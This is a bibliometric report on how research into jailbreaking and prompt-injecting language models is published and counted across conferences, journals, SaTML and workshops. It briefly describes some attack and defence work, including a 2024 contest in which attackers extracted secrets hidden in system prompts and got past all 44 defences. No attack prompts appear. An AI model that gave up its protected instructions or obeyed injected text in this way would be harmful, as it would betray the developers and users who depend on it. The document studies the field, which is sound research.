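| IEEE Access (journal) | 10 |
| AAAI, a general AI conference | 10 |
| International Conference on Computational Linguistics (COLING) | 9 |
| Electronics (journal) | 8 |
| Applied Sciences (journal) | 7 |

Lecture Notes in Computer Science ranks first, but it is a book series that publishes the proceedings of many conferences, so its rank doesn't reflect the output of any one community. The eight sources published 112 of the 410 papers (27%). The other 298 came from 95 sources, an average of about three each. A count limited to famous conferences would miss most of this literature, though many of the smaller sources may have published papers on privacy or other related subjects.

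The four main security conferences are missing from the table, as are ICLR, ICML and EMNLP, a language-processing conference about as large as the ACL meeting. Their absence doesn't mean that they published little, because databases often treat each year's proceedings as a separate source, which would divide a conference's papers among several small entries. CCS 2025, which had 16 papers on attacking or defending language models by the title count above, took place in October and may have been too recent for the databases.

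The most cited paper is "Jailbroken" by Wei and colleagues, one of the founding papers of 2023, with 313 citations. Greshake and colleagues' paper on prompt injection is second, with 187. It appeared at a workshop on AI security, so a count of main conference papers would have excluded it. Carlini and colleagues' 2023 paper on aligned models is third (113), and a 2024 AAAI paper by Qi and colleagues is fourth (87).

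The collection averages 4.093 citations per paper, or about 1,678 in total. The top four papers have 700 of those citations (42%), and the other 406 average 2.4 each. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so the low average is weak evidence about their quality.

### Recalculating the growth rate

Singh and Gupta's printed formula for the compound annual growth rate divides the first year's count by the last year's, instead of the reverse, which would give a growing field a negative rate. They or their software must have used the correct formula, because their result is positive.

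A compound annual growth rate of 114.07% over four years means that the last count was 21 times the first, since 21^(1/4) − 1 = 1.1407. The software probably compared 2022 with 2026, counting one paper for 2022 and 21 for 2026. The collection includes a small number of papers with a 2026 publication date that the databases had already indexed in 2025. Counts of 2 and 42 would give the same rate, but 42 is harder to describe as a small number.

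The paper shows its yearly counts only in a chart, but they can be roughly reconstructed from the average age of its documents, 0.337 years. The following calculation, made for this report in October 2026, assumes that the software measured age from 2025, so a 2024 paper is one year old and a 2026 paper is minus one. Measuring from 2026 would require at least 272 papers dated 2026, which can't be right.

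Counted from 2025, the 410 papers have a combined age of about 138 years. The one paper from 2022 adds 3 years and the 21 papers dated 2026 subtract 21, so the papers from 2023 and 2024 must add 156. If output rose every year up to 2025, as Singh and Gupta describe, between 234 and 283 of the papers are from 2025. Average annual growth from 2022 to 2025 would then be about 515% to 560%, roughly five times the published rate.

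Neither rate is a good measure of the field. If there had been two papers from 2022 instead of one, and still 21 from 2026, the published rate would have been 80%. The 2026 count also can't serve as an end point because it includes only papers that the databases listed before their publication date.

Another possible explanation is that the count grew by a factor of 21 from 2022 to 2025 and someone treated those four calendar years as four years of growth, which would also give a rate of 114.07%. The correct rate over three years would then be 176%. This explanation is also compatible with the average age, for example with 12 papers from 2022 and 252 from 2025. It is less likely, because the software would normally use 2026, the last year in the data.

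In the most likely reconstruction, 57% to 69% of the papers date from 2025, two years after jailbreak preprints became common.

### Leaving out papers that are only on arXiv

Much of that delay comes from excluding work that is available only on arXiv. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* covers 42 works on preventing misuse, but only 20 of them (48%) had passed peer review by August 2023, and few of the works it covers on vulnerabilities had. A database search that excluded arXiv-only work would have missed most of the vulnerability research at that time.

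The exclusion can also distort measured growth. If a larger share of papers reaches a journal or conference as a subject becomes established, the indexed literature grows faster than the research. But the count for the latest year will be too low if many papers are still under review.

It also removes important work. Singh and Gupta repeatedly cite the 2023 preprint by Zou and colleagues that introduced the GCG attack, but don't name it among the most cited papers in their collection, probably because it had no conference or journal version for the databases to index.

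### A review of automated red-teaming

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, report a roughly threefold rise from 2022 to 2025 in publications on red-teaming in which software generates the test inputs and usually judges the results. The yearly counts are 376, 569, 2,043 and 1,352. The 2025 count was 3.6 times that of 2022 but 34% lower than that of 2024.

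These figures are a poor measure of red-teaming research because the search was so broad. Srivastava and colleagues joined their terms with "or", and the list included "automated", "algorithmic" and "profanity". In Scopus, the search matched any open-access computer science paper in English with "automated" in its abstract, so a paper on automated timetabling would have been included.

The five databases returned more than 1.3 million results, and the team kept at most 1,000 from each.

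| Database | Search results | Records kept | Fit of the trend line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Digital Library | 41,460 | 500 | 0.08840 (probably 0.8840) |
| Google Scholar | 1,250,000 | 843 | 0.9644 |
| IEEE Xplore | 3,500 | 1,000 | 0.7795 |
| Scopus | 35,396 | 1,000 | 0.7548 |
| Web of Science | 5,690 | 997 | 0.8719 |
| Total | 1,336,046 | 4,340 | – |

The four yearly counts also add up to 4,340, so they describe the records the team kept, about 0.3% of the results, and not the number of papers published each year. If a database sorts results by relevance or citations, that order partly decides how many papers from each year reach the top 1,000. The fall in 2025 could come from such sorting, since new papers have few citations.

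The matching totals also show that the yearly counts include some papers more than once because they appear in several databases. Singh and Gupta removed 14% of their records as duplicates after searching only two databases, both of which Srivastava and colleagues also used.

The datasets mentioned in the collected papers are further evidence of low precision. They include CIFAR, MNIST and ImageNet, which are standard datasets for testing image classifiers. Srivastava and colleagues note that these datasets aren't directly associated with red-teaming and that the papers rarely mention actual red-teaming benchmarks, such as HarmBench. Papers on image classifiers and other automated systems probably make up much of the sample.

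The review left out arXiv because its papers aren't peer-reviewed, but Google Scholar also indexes preprints, so the exclusion was incomplete. Limiting the search to open-access papers could also bias the results, since the count can rise just because publishers make more papers free to read.

R² measures how closely points follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. The printed value for the ACM Digital Library, 0.08840, would mean almost no linear trend, but the text calls the trend strong. The obvious explanation is an extra zero after the decimal point.

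Even the corrected values are weak evidence of steady growth, because each line has only four points. About 13% of the time, random yearly figures would fit a rising or falling line as well as the Scopus figures do. R² also doesn't measure the speed of growth, since a slow rise can follow a line as closely as a fast one.

The trend lines also contradict the yearly totals. A line fitted to the four totals has an R² of only 0.55, according to a calculation made for this report in October 2026. If all five databases had rising trends with R² values of at least 0.75, as reported, their combined total would have an R² of at least 0.75 too. The trend lines must therefore use different numbers, perhaps the full search results, or contain further errors.

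### Papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL

There seems to be no published count of jailbreak papers at the three main language-processing conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL (the meeting of ACL's chapter for the Americas). The closest substitute is *Whose Safety?*, which used language models to sort 69,290 main conference papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its totals show how fast the three conferences grew.

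| Main conference papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 1,072 | 937 | 1,698 |
| EMNLP | 1,046 | 1,264 | 1,807 |
| NAACL | No meeting | 561 | 695 |
| Total | 2,118 | 2,762 | 4,200 |

The total number of papers almost doubled in two years, so the number of jailbreak papers would have almost doubled too if their share had stayed the same. Most of the increase in 2024 came from NAACL's return that year, so 2023 is an awkward starting point for any count that combines the three conferences.

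Other sources give nearly the same totals. Matt Post, director of the ACL Anthology, the free online archive of these conferences, announced 1,603 long and 98 short papers for ACL 2025 (Post (2025), in *Now available*), three more than in the table. *Whose Safety?* excluded papers without a usable abstract, which may explain the difference.

A count of main conference papers leaves out almost half of what these conferences accept. They also publish "Findings", a separate collection of papers that reviewers judged good enough to publish but that didn't get a place in the main conference. In 2024 the three conferences published 2,274 Findings papers and 2,771 main papers, according to *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references. A search of only the main volumes could therefore find far fewer jailbreak papers than a search of the whole Anthology.

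A paper's year of publication depends partly on the review system. All submissions to EMNLP 2025 first went through ACL Rolling Review, according to the EMNLP (2025) proceedings. Under this system, authors can get reviews before choosing a conference. Two jailbreak papers reviewed in the same month may therefore appear at different conferences, and even in different years.

### How much of this work is about attacks

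*Whose Safety?* classed 2,182 papers from all ten conferences as AI safety. The number rose from 160 in 2023 (1.5% of accepted papers) to 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Red-teaming was the main topic of 422 of the safety papers, adversarial robustness of 127 and safeguards of 124. These three topics make up 31% of the safety papers, close to the 34% in the AI Safety Research Tracker.

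The study doesn't break these subjects down by conference. According to the study, the four machine learning conferences published most of the safety papers, which leaves at most about 1,000 for ACL, EMNLP and NAACL over six years. At most 422 of those are on red-teaming, though some jailbreak papers may be under other headings.

Subtracting the tracker's figures for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from these totals wouldn't produce a reliable count either. The tracker has 298 papers on adversarial robustness at three conferences, more than twice as many as *Whose Safety?* has at ten. The tracker also includes 2026, but the size of the difference suggests that the two projects sort papers into subjects differently.

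To check the classifications, the researchers ran a second language model on samples of the papers, and one author judged every case in which the two models disagreed. The author agreed with the study's original label in 96 of 131 cases (73%). These were the hardest cases, so accuracy over all papers should be higher, but the check would miss errors that both models made.

### Why language-processing conferences took up jailbreaks

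Researchers at these conferences were studying harmful language before ChatGPT. *Whose Safety?* mentions a NAACL paper from 2021 on making language models less toxic and one from 2022 on classifiers for toxic language and hate speech. The 2025 ACL meeting hosted the ninth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms. Jailbreaks involve both harmful text and the models that generate it, which these researchers already studied.

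The figures in *Whose Safety?* also suggest a broader interest in the harms of AI. Safety and ethics papers together made up 10.9% of main conference papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, compared with 6.2% at the four machine learning conferences. The 10.9% figure was calculated by subtraction from the study's other totals. Because both percentages include ethics papers, much of the difference may come from work on social bias.

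*JailbreakRadar*, a long paper at ACL 2025, is an example of jailbreak research that evaluates existing attacks. Chu and colleagues sorted 17 attacks into a taxonomy and tested them on nine models with 160 forbidden questions from 16 categories, then against eight defences. Attacks that they call heuristic-based could achieve high success rates but were easy to defend against. A ranking based only on undefended models would therefore overstate the danger of those attacks.

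Three of the authors, Xinyue Shen, Michael Backes and Yang Zhang, also worked on the JailbreakHub study at CCS 2024. The same researchers can publish at a security conference one year and a language-processing conference the next, so growth at either may partly reflect where authors chose to submit their work.

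## SaTML, a conference for secure and trustworthy machine learning

Since 2023, researchers who attack and defend machine learning models have had their own conference, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). No paper title from its first two editions mentions jailbreaks, and neither does any talk title from the opening day of the fourth, in March 2026, though the subject seems an obvious fit for the conference. Most of those papers are about privacy, fairness and attacks on other kinds of model.

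### Planned before ChatGPT

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-created the conference. He and Patrick McDaniel chaired the first programme committee. The call for papers, which Papernot (2022) posted as *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, covers the weaknesses and robustness of machine learning systems. Its stated goal is a "unified, coherent scientific community".

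The organisers wanted to bring together people who had been meeting at other events. In Wyllie's report *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* (2024), Papernot says the community began at workshops and at machine learning and security conferences, and now has "its own home".

Papernot posted the call for papers on 20 May 2022. Submissions were due on 1 September, and the committee planned to announce its decisions on 15 November, 15 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee could ask for a major revision, so a few papers may have received their final decision in December, but these had also met the September deadline. The conference met from 8 to 10 February 2023. Interest in ChatGPT jailbreaks therefore can't have caused the founding of SaTML, and it had almost no chance to influence the first programme.

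That programme had nine sessions, according to the contents list from IEEE (2023), the engineering society that publishes the proceedings. The largest, "Integrity at Inference", had 9 of the 40 papers and covered adversarial examples and related problems. Privacy and verification had five papers each, and fairness had four. The largest session included "'Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients': Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial ML Research and Practice". By then, forum users were also attacking ChatGPT without computing gradients, by writing jailbreaks by hand.

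### Language models in the titles

The table counts papers whose titles name a language model or a system built on one, or mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, the same rule used for Waseda University's list. This original count, made in October 2026, uses dblp's *SaTML 2023* and *SaTML 2024* and, for the opening day of the 2026 meeting, IEEE SaTML's *Program*.

| Edition | Papers | On language models | On jailbreaks |
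|---|---|---|---|
| Raleigh, February 2023 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Toronto, April 2024 | 34 | 3 (8.8%) | 0 |
| Copenhagen, April 2025 | 47 to 58 (estimate) | – | – |
| Munich, March 2026, Monday's talks only | 21 | 5 (24%) | 0 |

None of these sources gives the number of submissions, so they can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. They also can't show whether reviewers rejected jailbreak papers or authors sent them elsewhere.

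The closest title in 2023 is "Counterfactual Sentence Generation with Plug-and-Play Perturbation", which is about producing text but doesn't name a model. The 2024 count leaves out a doubtful paper on "vision-language models" and includes three others, which are about tracing a model's answers to their sources, security flaws in AI-written code, and the causes of slow responses. IEEE (2024) lists all three in a session on forensic analysis, which studies why a model produced a particular output.

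The session on adversarial examples and similar attacks shrank from nine papers in 2023 to three in 2024, but papers on language models didn't replace them. Papers on attacks during training, such as backdoors, rose from three to six. With programmes this small, either change could be due to chance. Language models were more prominent in the keynotes and tutorials than in the papers. Wyllie describes a keynote on watermarks for AI-generated text and images, and a tutorial on finding copyrighted documents in a language model's training data.

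The estimate for 2025 comes from the length of the proceedings, which IEEE (2025) gives as 1,026 pages. The average paper was 17.6 pages long in 2023 and 21.8 in 2024, so 1,026 pages would hold between 47 and 58 papers. IEEE SaTML's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a series of social media posts, describes 23 talks from the last day and a half of the conference. Eleven are about privacy, and none of the descriptions mentions a language model. Because sessions group similar papers, the earlier talks may have covered quite different topics.

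The total number of papers accepted for 2026 is unclear. According to the programme, all accepted papers have posters, "numbered #1–#123". But three days with as many talks as Monday would give only about 63 talks, so these may be submission numbers, with gaps where the committee rejected a paper.

### What the 2026 papers are about

Five of Monday's 21 talks in 2026 were about language models. Another, based on interviews with security chiefs about "generative AI systems", is borderline. If Monday's talks were a random sample, the share for the whole meeting could be anywhere from about 8% to 47%. The uncertainty is even larger because the sample wasn't random: three of the five talks were in the same session. The share is probably still higher than the 8.3% at NDSS 2026, which is unsurprising for a conference devoted to machine learning.

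None of the five abstracts contains the word "jailbreak". The closest is "BinaryShield", a Microsoft system that lets separate AI services warn each other about attacks without sharing their users' messages. The service that detects an attack removes personal details from the message, turns it into a short fingerprint and adds random noise before sharing it. The abstract uses the term "prompt injection" for the attacks, but the system analyses prompts that users send, so some of the attacks could be jailbreaks under OWASP's broader usage.

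"Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter" describes a separate model that removes hostile instructions from outside material before the main language model reads it. According to the abstract, this reduced attack success rates to near zero on several benchmarks. Of the other two papers with "LLM" in their titles, one is about information that a model can hide in its own outputs, and the other is about fingerprints that prove who owns a model.

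The fifth paper, "Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption" by Xiang and colleagues, applies an older kind of robustness research to language models. It deals with systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker may have planted false passages. The defence splits the passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers, so a few false passages can corrupt only a few groups. For some questions, the team can prove a minimum quality of answer even if the attacker knows the defence and can write anything in a limited number of passages.

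Limiting the number of planted passages constrains the attacker in a way that Rando and colleagues find missing in jailbreak research, and this makes a mathematical guarantee possible. The approach would be hard to transfer to jailbreaks, which usually come from a user who can type anything.

Traditional robustness research was just as common on Monday, with five talks on adversarial inputs to other systems or defences against those inputs. The systems included fraud detectors for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, models that work on tables of data, and programs that trace AI-generated images to their source. The remaining 11 talks were mostly about privacy, fairness, explanations and training models across several organisations.

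### The 2024 language model contest

SaTML contributed more to research on attacking language models through its competition track than through its early papers. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a security contest in which players tried to obtain a secret string hidden in a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it.

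In the first phase, teams built defences to stop the model from revealing a secret. In the second, they tried to extract the secrets that other teams' defences protected. The contest drew 163 teams, which submitted 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44 of these, and the attacks produced 137,063 chats.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned* reports that attackers got past all 44 defences at least once. That is a harsh standard, since there were about 3,100 chats per accepted defence and one success was enough. The result shows that no defence was reliable against determined attackers, but not how often a typical attack worked.

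The contest also had a clear measure of success, since an attacker either obtained the secret string or didn't. But keeping one string secret is a much narrower task than refusing every harmful request, and a defence that does well at one may do badly at the other.

Extracting the secret counts as a jailbreak under the definition used here, because the developer had configured the model to withhold it and the user was the attacker. However, a title search for "jailbreak" would miss the contest report, and a count by venue would include it under NeurIPS, which published it, rather than SaTML.

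Later competitions have been as varied as the papers. One in 2025 tested how well Android malware detectors held up over time and under attack. The 2026 programme had two capture-the-flag contests, one on AI agents and one on databases designed to protect privacy.

### The calls for 2023 and 2026

Neither the 2023 call nor the 2026 call mentions language models, jailbreaks or prompt injection. The list of topics changed in other ways:

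- It became shorter, with 8 entries instead of 11.
- New attacks and new defences moved to the top, while trustworthy data curation went from first place to last.
- Fairness and interpretability now share an entry, and accountability and transparency are gone.
- "Securely and safely integrating ML into systems" became "Secure and safe machine learning in practice".

The 2026 list of topics is in IEEE SaTML's *Fourth IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Attacks and defences had already moved to the top of the 2025 list, in *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The 2025 list also included "Machine learning system security", which is not on the 2026 list.

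Together, the changes give security slightly more emphasis than the social side of trustworthiness. They are weak evidence of what the committee wanted, since both lists are open-ended and a shorter entry can cover the same work. A paper on jailbreaks would have fitted under attacks or defences in either year.

### Early rejection and a two-week revision

SaTML's original review process combined practices from machine learning and security conferences. Under the full 2023 call (IEEE SaTML's *IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*), authors and reviewers exchanged anonymous messages before the decision, much as they do at machine learning conferences. The committee could invite major revisions of a limited number of papers, to be reviewed by the same reviewers, as security conferences do. If another conference had rejected a paper, its authors had to attach the old reviews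 and explain how they had responded to them.

The 2026 process added an early rejection, according to the dates in IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

| Stage | Date | Time since submission |
|---|---|---|
| Submission deadline | 24 September 2025 | – |
| Early rejection | 29 October 2025 | 5 weeks |
| Discussion and revision | 19 November to 3 December 2025 | 8 to 10 weeks |
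| Decision | 10 December 2025 | 11 weeks |
| Conference | 23 to 25 March 2026 | 26 weeks |

Early rejections went out six weeks before the other decisions, so authors could submit elsewhere sooner. This is especially useful for jailbreak papers, which become outdated quickly. Reviewers could then concentrate on the remaining papers. Authors had two weeks to discuss and revise these, which is enough for corrections and small experiments but not for testing an attack on a new set of models.

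The wait from submission to decision was also about 11 weeks for the 2023 meeting, so it has hardly changed. Even with a round of revision, SaTML is about as fast as the large machine learning conferences. But unlike the four main security conferences, it has only one deadline a year.

One search in October 2026 found no call for papers for SaTML 2027. The search may have missed the call, since the deadline would already have passed if SaTML kept to its previous calendar.

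### Too small to be a main home for jailbreak research

SaTML's first two editions published 74 papers on all subjects. Waseda's list has 73 titles that are clearly about language models for August 2026 alone. Even if every SaTML paper had been about jailbreaks, they would have made up only a small part of the literature.

None of the 55 titles from SaTML's 2024 edition and the opening day in 2026 contains the word "jailbreak". At NDSS 2026, 1.9% of titles did. At that rate, about one of the 55 SaTML titles would be expected to contain the word, and there would be a 35% chance of finding none. SaTML may therefore be as open to jailbreak papers as NDSS is. If jailbreaks had made up a tenth of its papers, however, the chance of finding none would be about 0.3%.

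Competition for papers may be part of the explanation. SaTML's deadline is now in late September, close to ICLR's. Authors generally can't submit the same paper to two conferences at once, and many would choose ICLR, which is larger and better known.

Carlini's publications fit this explanation. He co-wrote a paper on models that run on phones and similar devices for SaTML 2023 and one on evading classifiers for SaTML 2024, but his 2023 paper on aligned models appeared at NeurIPS. One author's choices are weak evidence, but they show that researchers could support the new conference and still publish their jailbreak work elsewhere.

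## Workshops and competitions on attacks against language models

Workshops took up jailbreaks faster than SaTML did. In December 2023, a jailbreak paper won the best paper award at a new NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language models. In October 2025, AISec, a workshop at CCS, had two papers with "jailbreak" in the title, while the main conference had none. By 2026, many organisers were moving on to attacks on AI agents. Workshop papers are hard to add to other counts because most can appear again at a conference.

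### From altered images to agents

AdvML-Frontiers began at ICML in July 2022 as a workshop on adversarial machine learning in general. *New Frontiers in AdvML* (AdvML Frontiers, 2022) invited work ranging from theory to applications. By the third edition, in December 2024, the organisers had turned to large multimodal models, which handle both images and text. *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (NeurIPS, 2024) attributes the change to recent breakthroughs in such models. The workshop's website lists no later edition.

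Workshops on language models and other generative AI followed the release of ChatGPT. *The ART of Safety*, a 2023 workshop at the ACL's Asia-Pacific conference (AACL), invited papers on adversarial testing and red-teaming. The workshop on next-generation AI safety at ICML 2024 had a wider remit that included content moderation and training methods (ICML, 2024).

At NeurIPS 2024, at least four workshops over two days were open to jailbreak papers. AdvML-Frontiers and SoLaR, the workshop on socially responsible language models, met on 14 December. *Red Teaming GenAI* and the *Safe Generative AI Workshop* (NeurIPS, 2024) met the next day. Red Teaming GenAI was probably the closest to jailbreak research. Its organisers mention defences against jailbreaks in their call, although their definition of red-teaming also covers privacy breaches and copyright violations.

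In 2026 the new subject was agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* (2026), which describes the second edition of a workshop that started at ICLR, says that companies are deploying agents rapidly while research on their safety and security lags behind. ICML's *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* (2026), which describes another workshop, argues that earlier work on reliability mostly tested chat models, whereas an agent may run for hundreds of steps, each depending on what the agent did and stored earlier.

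Some older workshops also changed their focus. The computer vision conference CVPR has a long-running workshop on adversarial machine learning. CVPR (2025) still listed attacks on computer vision tasks among the workshop's topics, but in 2026 its subject was the safety of vision-language agents. CVPR's *The 6th Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision* states that jailbreaks and injected instructions have made it possible to attack these systems in ways that go beyond changing pixels. Among smaller security workshops, SiMLA (2026) added an emphasis on agents, and SECAI (2026) lists prompt injection under agent security.

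| Workshop | Editions from 2022 on | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| AISec | CCS, every year (the first was in 2008) | 24 (2025) |
| AdvML-Frontiers | ICML 2022 and 2023, NeurIPS 2024 | – |
| ART of Safety | AACL 2023 | – |
| SoLaR | NeurIPS 2023 and 2024, COLM 2025 | 60 (2023), 71 (2024) |
| Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models | ICLR 2024 | – |
| Next Generation of AI Safety | ICML 2024 | – |
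| Red Teaming GenAI | NeurIPS 2024 | – |
| Safe Generative AI | NeurIPS 2024 | – |
| Building Trust in Language Models | ICLR 2025 | – |
| LLMSEC | ACL 2025 | – |
| Foundations of Language Model Security | EurIPS 2025 | – |
| Agents in the Wild | ICLR 2026, ICML 2026 | – (235 submissions at ICLR) |
| Principled Design for Trustworthy AI | ICLR 2026 | – |
| Failure Modes in Agentic AI | ICML 2026 | – |
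| Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision | CVPR, sixth edition in 2026 | – |
| SECAI | ESORICS 2026 | – |

The paper counts are original counts from October 2026, and a dash means the programme wasn't counted. The table isn't a complete list, and it leaves out NeurIPS 2026, whose workshops don't meet until December.

A longer list of workshops doesn't measure growth in research, because conferences decide how many to accept. ICLR accepted 40 across all subjects for 2026, according to LNCC's *ICLR 2026 Workshops Open Opportunities for Paper Submissions*. Organisers also have to guess what people will be working on. ICLR's deadline for workshop proposals was 10 October 2025, more than six months before the workshops met. The focus on agents looks like a sound guess, since titles with "agent" also became more common in Waseda University's list between October 2025 and August 2026.

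### SoLaR, where jailbreaks were prominent but few

SoLaR is meant to bring together researchers in AI safety and in fairness and ethics, as well as technical and policy researchers. Its call for submissions (SoLaR, 2024) lists nine technical topics, including "security and privacy" and "auditing, red-teaming, and evaluations". The call's reading list includes the 2023 papers on aligned models by Carlini and colleagues and by Zou and colleagues, though the word "jailbreak" isn't in the call.

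The following original count, made in October 2026, uses the 2023 and 2024 programmes of the NeurIPS workshop *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 60 | 71 |
| "Jailbreak" in the title, alone or in a longer word | 2 (3.3%) | 4 (5.6%) |
| "Adversarial" in the title, without "jailbreak" | 1 | 3 |
| Invited talks | 6 | 5 |

With numbers this small, the rise from two to four could easily be chance. Jailbreaks were more prominent in 2023 than two papers out of 60 suggests. "Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4" won the best paper award, and Andy Zou gave one of the six invited talks, "Universal Jailbreaks". In 2024, Zico Kolter, who had worked with Zou on the GCG attack, gave an invited talk on the robustness of language models.

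Most of the programme was about other subjects. At least ten of the 60 papers in 2023 were about social bias, stereotypes or fairness. Even a workshop entirely about language models can have a much smaller share of jailbreak papers than the language-model part of Waseda's list.

The 2023 programme includes abstracts, so it can also be used to test keyword searches. Three papers are mainly about jailbreak attacks. A title search finds two but misses "AutoDAN: Automatic and Interpretable Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models". Searching the abstracts finds all three, plus two more. One uses a model trained on reversed text to look for prompts that lead to a chosen output, which is close to red-teaming. The other is about learning from human feedback and mentions jailbreaks only because its method made models less vulnerable to them.

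Counting entries on the programme page instead of papers would give the wrong total. Four entries in 2023 have "jailbreak" in the title, but one is Zou's talk and another is the talk for the best paper. That talk is listed as "Low Resources Language Jailbreak GPT-4", with the first author's name in a different order, so removing exact duplicates would probably leave both the talk and the paper in the count.

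Two of the four jailbreak titles in 2024 contain the word "failures". One of them, "Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models", opened the contributed talks, according to the SoLaR schedule. Workshops may be a good place for negative results, which are often hard to publish at large conferences. But the two papers have seven authors in common, so they could equally reflect one group's habits.

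In 2025, SoLaR moved from NeurIPS to COLM, a newer conference devoted to language models, and kept the same nine technical topics. COLM's *Third Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) 2025* (2025) gives no reason for the move.

### AISec before and after ChatGPT

AISec is much older than SoLaR and belongs to the security community. Its 2022 edition met on 11 November, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't have included papers on ChatGPT jailbreaks. ACM's proceedings, *AISec'22* (2022), open with a session on privacy. The first three papers listed in dblp's *15th AISec@CCS 2022* (2022) are about membership inference, a privacy attack on training data.

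Privacy came first again in the 2023 proceedings (ACM, 2023), but that year's best-known paper was about prompt injection. In "Not what you've signed up for", Greshake and colleagues argued that this technique lets an attacker manipulate a chatbot without having access to it. They posted the paper as a preprint in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and AISec published it in November.

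Unlike most of the workshops in the table, AISec has formal proceedings, which is probably why the databases that Singh and Gupta searched included Greshake and colleagues' paper.

By 2025, attacks on language models had become one of AISec's main subjects. Seven of the 24 papers in that year's programme (29%) were about attacking or defending language models, according to an original count made in October 2026 from ACM (2025), using the same rule as for the security conferences. Three were on prompt injection and two were on jailbreaks. The sixth was on software that loads documents for a chatbot, and the seventh was on the loss of safety when a model is trained on cybersecurity data. The count excludes a borderline paper on making language models forget data, which would raise the total to eight.

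At CCS itself, 5.1% of papers that year were on attacking or defending language models. CCS covers all of computer security, so its machine learning sessions are a fairer comparison with AISec. In those sessions, 11 of 54 papers (20%) were on this topic, compared with 29% at AISec, and the difference could be due to chance.

Older subjects remain important at AISec. The 2025 best paper was about detecting phishing emails, and the call for papers still lists spam, botnets and malware. It mentions "securing AI agents" but not jailbreaks or prompt injection. The keynotes changed faster than the call for papers. One keynote in 2024 was on the risks of generative AI (ACM, 2024), and two of the three in 2025 were about agents.

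### Quick feedback and a place to meet

ICLR asks workshop organisers to plan schedules that encourage lively debate and new ideas. A quick decision on a paper may matter just as much to authors in a fast-moving field.

| Workshop | Submission deadline | Decision | Days to decision | Days to the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvML-Frontiers 2024 | 30 August | 9 October | 40 | 106 |
| SoLaR 2024 | 14 September | 9 October | 25 | 91 |
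| SoLaR 2025 | 27 June | 24 July | 27 | 105 |
| AISec 2025 | 3 July | 10 August | 38 | 106 |
| ICLR 2026 workshops (suggested dates) | 30 January | 1 March at the latest | 30 | 86 |

Authors who submit to workshops hear back within about four to six weeks, compared with 11 weeks at SaTML and more than four months at NeurIPS. The organisers of the ICML workshop on failures in agents promised decisions 11 days after their deadline. Reviewers can't repeat experiments in that time, so acceptance at a workshop is weaker evidence that a result is correct.

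Authors still wait about three months or a little longer to present at the workshop, and by then the preprint may already have been online for some time. Unlike with a preprint alone, they also get comments from reviewers and a chance to talk to people from other fields.

Alina Oprea's appearances show how workshops connect security and machine learning. Oprea, a security researcher and co-author of NIST's attack taxonomy, had a paper on privacy attacks at SoLaR in 2023. In 2024 she gave keynotes at both AISec, part of a security conference, and AdvML-Frontiers, part of a machine learning conference. Companies also take part in workshops. The programme of EurIPS's *Foundations of Language Model Security* includes a talk by Luca Kellner of the security company Snyk on breaking into and protecting agents already in use.

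### One piece of work, three entries

Most machine learning workshops are non-archival, which means that they don't publish formal proceedings and authors can submit the same work to a conference later. Rules on work that is already under review or published elsewhere vary:

- In 2021, the organisers behind ICML's *A Blessing in Disguise* (2021), a workshop on adversarial machine learning, considered only work that hadn't appeared at a peer-reviewed venue.
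- AdvML-Frontiers allowed authors in 2024 to submit a paper to the workshop while another venue was reviewing it, and specifically allowed NeurIPS submissions. The same paper could therefore appear at the main conference and at a workshop in the same week.
- The 2026 workshop in ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* is non-archival too, but according to the call posted by UC San Diego, submissions had to be original and not already accepted elsewhere.

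Even the stricter rules only prevent a paper from appearing at a conference first and a workshop second. Papers more often appear at the workshop first, as the AutoDAN paper did at SoLaR, and the rules don't prevent that.

| Date | Where it appeared | Title after "AutoDAN:" |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Preprint | "Automatic and Interpretable Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models" |
| December 2023 | SoLaR workshop at NeurIPS | The same |
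| October 2024 | COLM main conference | "Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models" |

Adding up preprints, workshop papers and conference papers would count this work three times, twice under 2023 and once under 2024. Removing exact duplicate titles would still leave two entries. Matching on the name "AutoDAN" would wrongly remove "AutoDAN: Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models", an ICLR 2024 paper by a different team. An accurate count requires comparing authors and abstracts.

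A paper can also appear at a workshop before it is posted as a preprint. Bullwinkel's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2024) appeared at Red Teaming GenAI in December 2024, and the preprint followed in January 2025. A count by venue therefore places it a year earlier than a count of preprints.

Double counting affects growth rates when the number of workshops changes. Suppose researchers produce 100 jailbreak papers in each of two years. Ten also appear at workshops in the first year and 50 in the second, because there are more workshops. The combined total rises 36%, from 110 to 150, although the amount of research is the same.

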